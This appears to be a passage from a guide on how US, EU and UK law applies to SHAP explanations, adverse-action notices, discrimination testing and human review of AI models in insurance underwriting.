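A 2021 Colorado statute forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through external consumer data or models that use it. Such data includes credit history and purchasing habits when an insurer uses them to supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors, so a model that uses only the application form and medical records may fall outside the rule. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* confirms that life insurers using external data have needed a governance and risk management framework since 14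 November 2023. Mondaq wrote in autumn 2026 that Colorado had not yet adopted implementing rules. That cannot be true of the governance regulation, but it may refer to a separate rule on statistical testing, which the state proposed for life insurers in 2023.

The AI Act classifies AI used for risk assessment and pricing for individuals as high-risk in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027. The applicant's right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter, so an insurer should take advice before assuming that the postponement covers it.

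### Reasons for the applicant

The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes the oldest of these duties and requires insurers to explain the least. An insurer that refuses cover or charges more because of a consumer report must tell the applicant. A consumer report is information about a person from an outside agency, such as a credit history. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, also treated the prescription histories sold to life and health insurers as consumer reports. In the notice, the insurer must name the agency, state that the agency did not make the decision, and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, but it does not have to explain the model.

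An insurer that relies on SHAP could misjudge when it must send an adverse-action notice. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about car insurance, the US Supreme Court held that a decision is "based on" a report only if the report was a necessary condition for it. The test compares the insurer's decision with the one it would have made without taking the report into account.

Suppose a model declines any applicant who scores above 0. One applicant scores 0.03, and their credit history has a SHAP value of 0.05, the shortest bar on the screen. If a rerun with a neutral credit history gives −0.02, the credit report changed the outcome and the insurer owes a notice. Conversely, the earlier applicant's blood-pressure prescription had a long bar, but the recommendation stayed the same without it. The length of a bar therefore doesn't show whether the insurer owes a notice. An insurer can avoid having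 to work this out by sending a notice after every adverse decision that involved a report.

Some states, including California, also require insurers to give applicants the specific reasons for an adverse underwriting decision, either immediately or on written request. A reason code such as "raised blood sugar" could meet this requirement if it matches what the insurer actually relied on.

New York expects more under Circular Letter No. 7. The reasons for a decision should cover all the information the insurer relied on, with its source. The notice should also disclose that the insurer uses AI or outside data, and that the applicant can request the specific data behind the decision. An insurer can't cite a vendor's trade secrets to justify vague reasons.

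A chart of the four largest SHAP values would probably fall short of this standard, because the smaller contributions it leaves out can decide the case. The full list of inputs, with their values and sources, would be more useful to applicants than the SHAP values, because they can check whether an HbA1c of 8.1% is their own result but cannot check a contribution of +1.1. Colorado's governance regulation similarly requires insurers to be able to give people the information they need to take meaningful action after an adverse decision.

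### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. To use health data in these decisions, an insurer also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so it can't rely on the contract exception alone to decline someone automatically on medical grounds.

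The words "right to obtain an explanation" appear only in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in case C-203/22. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges relied on Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. They held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.

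The judges ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough to comply. They suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation much better than a SHAP chart. To follow it, the insurer can rerun the model with a changed input and tell the applicant, for example, that it would have offered cover with a loading if their HbA1c had been 6.1% instead of 8.1%. SHAP can still help the insurer find which inputs to describe in words. But a row of numbers in log-odds, counted from an average over background data, is hardly easier for most applicants to understand than the formula the judges rejected.

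If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. An insurer therefore can't refuse to give an explanation simply because a vendor owns the model.

Article 15 adds this duty only for automated decisions covered by Article 22, so an insurer whose underwriters genuinely decide each case may be exempt from it. For life and health insurance, Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these cases, because it also applies to decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. The applicant can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

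SHAP explains only the model's recommendation, and the underwriter may decide for other reasons. Suppose the model recommends a loading because of HbA1c and BMI, but the underwriter declines the case after reading about a pending biopsy. A SHAP chart would show the applicant HbA1c and BMI but omit the biopsy, which was the reason for the decline. The insurer needs to record the underwriter's reasons as well as the model's SHAP values.

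### Nine legal experts look at SHAP plots

There is a little direct evidence on how lawyers judge SHAP, though it concerns credit rather than insurance. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) collected nine usable questionnaires from experts in law and AI and interviewed six of them. In the study's scenario, an imaginary EU bank used a random forest trained on German credit data to give each customer a risk score, and refused a loan unless the score was below 0.5. The experts answered the questionnaire as the bank's in-house legal adviser, while the explanations were meant for an ordinary customer.

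The experts saw SHAP values and the output of two methods that describe what would have to change for the decision to be different. DiCE produces several alternative customers, similar to the real one, whom the model would accept. LORE gives one rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite decision. State and colleagues asked whether the experts found the explanations understandable, complete and compliant with the GDPR.

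The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not declare any of the methods compliant. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation helped people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest the decision. This suggests that adding alternatives to a SHAP chart would not be enough if the customer still couldn't tell what to challenge.

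Nine people cannot represent the legal profession, and the study tested particular displays, so better wording might have changed some answers. The scenario may also have favored the explanations more than real life would, because the experts could assume that the bank provided them voluntarily and had not manipulated them. State and colleagues point out that a bank and its customer may have different interests. The same is true of an insurer defending a refusal and the applicant it refused.

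Earlier guidance from EU data-protection authorities, which State and colleagues describe, gives a better idea of what to add. It recommends telling people which categories of data the organisation used, why they are relevant and how it used the resulting profile to decide. SHAP values don't show why a category is relevant. A bar for occupation in a SHAP chart shows that the model used it, but the insurer has to explain why a person's job should affect their premium.

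### Evidence for the examiner

An examiner needs to know how the insurer controls the model across all its cases. Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* shows what this involves. Exhibit A counts the insurer's AI systems, Exhibit B covers governance, Exhibit C covers high-risk models, and Exhibit D covers the data those models use. Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the risk is low.

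A model stays in scope even when a person makes the decision. The NAIC counts a system as having direct consumer impact if it automates or augments decisions about matters such as eligibility and premiums. A model that recommends that underwriters decline applications fits that definition.

Several questions in Version 5.0 bear on explanations and review:

- how the company ensures that models recommending or making decisions are explainable
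- whether there is a human in the loop, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system
- the model's limitations, including inputs outside the range of its training data
- how the company tested the model before use and monitors its accuracy and drift afterwards

SHAP mainly helps answer the question about explainability. An insurer could reasonably offer a whole-model summary, dependence plots and saved explanations of individual cases as evidence. It would need test results and counts of similar cases to answer the questions about accuracy and unusual inputs.

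Regulators also care about reproducing old decisions. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026), a presentation at NAIC's August meeting listed five considerations for judging the risk of an AI use. These included whether the insurer can reconstruct and explain the system's outputs, and how dependent it is on outside firms, including whether it can test, challenge and override a vendor's system. To reconstruct and explain an output, the insurer needs the saved records described earlier, not just a picture of the SHAP chart.

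Version 7.0 narrows some of the examiners' questions and makes others more probing. According to Legal 500, examiners can ask whether the people who validate a model are independent of its developers, and which changes to the model trigger a new validation. Retraining the model or changing the background data could be among those changes. The draft also pairs questions with requests for documents, so that examiners don't have to rely on management's description of how a control works.

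Regulators may also exclude GLMs and some other predictive models, such as fixed mathematical formulas, from the whole Supplement, on the ground that rate filings already give enough oversight of them. Industry had suggested basing the exclusion on whether a model is static and transparent. A boosted-tree model is static between releases, so an insurer might offer SHAP charts as proof that it is also transparent. This would be weak evidence, because two models can produce identical SHAP charts for an applicant but different predictions once an entry in the applicant's data is corrected. The exclusion remains at the regulator's discretion in any case.

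The draft also removes a question about testing for "proxy relationships", which industry groups had opposed. Examiners may be less likely to ask about the kind of indirect effect that SHAP charts don't show. The law on discrimination has not changed. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026) quotes NAIC's position that existing insurance laws apply whether people, algorithms or vendors make the decisions.

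In Europe, EIOPA's *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) sets out how supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI. It is aimed at systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as those for car insurance, so it is only indirectly relevant to medical underwriting. EIOPA expects insurers to fit explanations to the people who receive them, which supports giving customers and supervisors separate material. The Opinion does not require SHAP or any other tool.

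### Legal tests for unfair discrimination

Insurers discriminate between people by charging them according to risk. State laws in America generally forbid life insurers to treat people differently when their risk is the same, and they prohibit some grounds, such as race, outright. New York's circular letter sets out a procedure for applying these principles. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) lists the letter's main expectations as an analysis for unfair discrimination, proof of actuarial validity and a governance framework. Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7* (2024) notes that the letter applies to insurers authorised in New York and does not follow the NAIC bulletin.

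The analysis has three steps. The insurer first checks whether the system has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group or on people in similar circumstances. If so, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference, and must change the system if it finds none. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory alternative.

The earlier example of part-time work shows how this could go. Its invented model declined 157 of every 1,000 women and 126 of every 1,000 men, although the two groups were equally healthy. New York suggests several measures for the first step, and they give different impressions of these figures:

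adverse impact ratio = 84.3% accepted / 87.4% accepted ≈ 0.96

denial odds ratio = (157/843) / (126/874) ≈ 1.29

Women do almost as well as men by the first measure, but their odds of a refusal are 29% higher by the second. An examiner would want to see both measures and the number of applicants, because either result could occur by chance in a small sample.

SHAP can help identify which inputs cause a difference between groups, and the letter includes Shapley values among the methods for doing this. In this example, the average SHAP value for part-time work is +0.125 among women and −0.125 among men. This gap of 0.25 accounts for the whole difference in their average log-odds. The insurer would have no health reason to keep part-time work as an input, and without it the model would decline about 119 of every 1,000 applicants of either sex.

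Actuarial validity is harder to show for a model like the one from Lloyd's, which learned to match past underwriters' decisions. Its accuracy and SHAP values don't prove that the people it declines or charges higher premiums are riskier. An insurer would need claims data or medical evidence to show that.

Colorado uses a different test. Using external data, or a model that relies on it, can be unfair discrimination when the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, such as race, and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people who share that characteristic. The negative outcome must also exceed what the data's link to the insurance risk can reasonably justify. The insurer therefore has to measure both the gap between groups and how much of that gap reflects a real difference in losses.

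Under a 2011 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, insurers may not use sex to set different premiums or benefits for individuals, even where statistics support a difference. They may still use a genuine risk factor that is more common in one sex. A SHAP chart with no bar for sex shows that the model does not take sex as an input, but it can't show whether a factor like part-time work is a genuine risk factor.

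The UK applies a similar rule on sex and has a special provision for disability. An insurer may treat a disabled person less favourably only if it relies on relevant information from a reliable source and acts reasonably. The earlier model added a loading for one mild episode of depression because underwriters always had. If the depression counted as a disability, that loading would be hard to defend under this test. The SHAP bar of +0.9 would not justify the loading, because it shows only that the model follows the underwriters' practice.

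### What human review must achieve

Version 7.0 of the Supplement gives the most concrete American standard for reviewers. According to Legal 500, it directs regulators to consider three things:

- whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether documented overrides actually occur
- whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate the tool's performance
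- whether the process supports effective oversight and the insurer can show that it works, for instance through override and escalation rates

An underwriter who needs a manager's signature for every override has less authority than the job description suggests, and SHAP explanations don't change that. Qualifications also matter, because an underwriter may know exactly what HbA1c measures but not what a base value is, or why correcting an entry with a longer bar might not change the decision. The second bullet concerns the tool's performance, so medical experience alone may not be enough, and the insurer should keep records of underwriters' training on the model.

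Override rates are useful to an examiner mainly as a warning. If reviewers had changed none of 5,000 recommendations, the examiner would have good reason to doubt their authority or attention. A higher rate would prove little, and reviewers could easily raise it by making trivial changes between neighbouring loadings. Results from tests with planted errors would be much better evidence, and the draft allows them because it lists override rates only as examples.

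New York's letter focuses more on the organisation around the reviewer. Foley & Lardner's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* (2024) describes a framework that should include oversight by the board, senior management and qualified personnel. None of these people needs a single applicant's SHAP values. A board would learn more from how many wrongful declines reviewers caught and how many they missed.

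In the EU, the quality of human review can determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Under guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who sees only the recommendation and a SHAP chart can't do that, because the chart covers only the data the model received.

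In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when refusing a loan. The case concerned a score that the lender got from another company, so it does not settle how the law treats an insurer's own model. But an insurer whose underwriters accept nearly every recommended decline should expect a similar argument that the model's recommendation is itself the decision. Its override records would then be evidence about whether Article 22 applies, as well as about the quality of review.

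Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of the danger of overreliance. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that builds its own model will have both sets of duties.

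SHAP could count as one of the interpretation tools that Article 14 mentions, but a display that helps reviewers interpret a model's output may also encourage the overreliance that the article is meant to guard against. In the fraud experiment, some versions of SHAP made people more confident, but none reliably made them more accurate. A provider would therefore have little evidence for claiming that a SHAP chart protects against overreliance. Article 14 sets no minimum performance standard for reviewers, so insurers will have to decide what to measure and be ready to defend that choice.

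The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the central test has been whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision, taking account of how far profiling produced it. The Act relaxed the limits on automated decisions in general but kept tighter conditions for those based on health data, so life and health insurers gain less from it than others. People subject to a significant automated decision can still get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty also requires financial firms to communicate with retail customers in a way they can understand. For most applicants, that means a few plain sentences about the facts that affected the decision and how to correct any errors in them.
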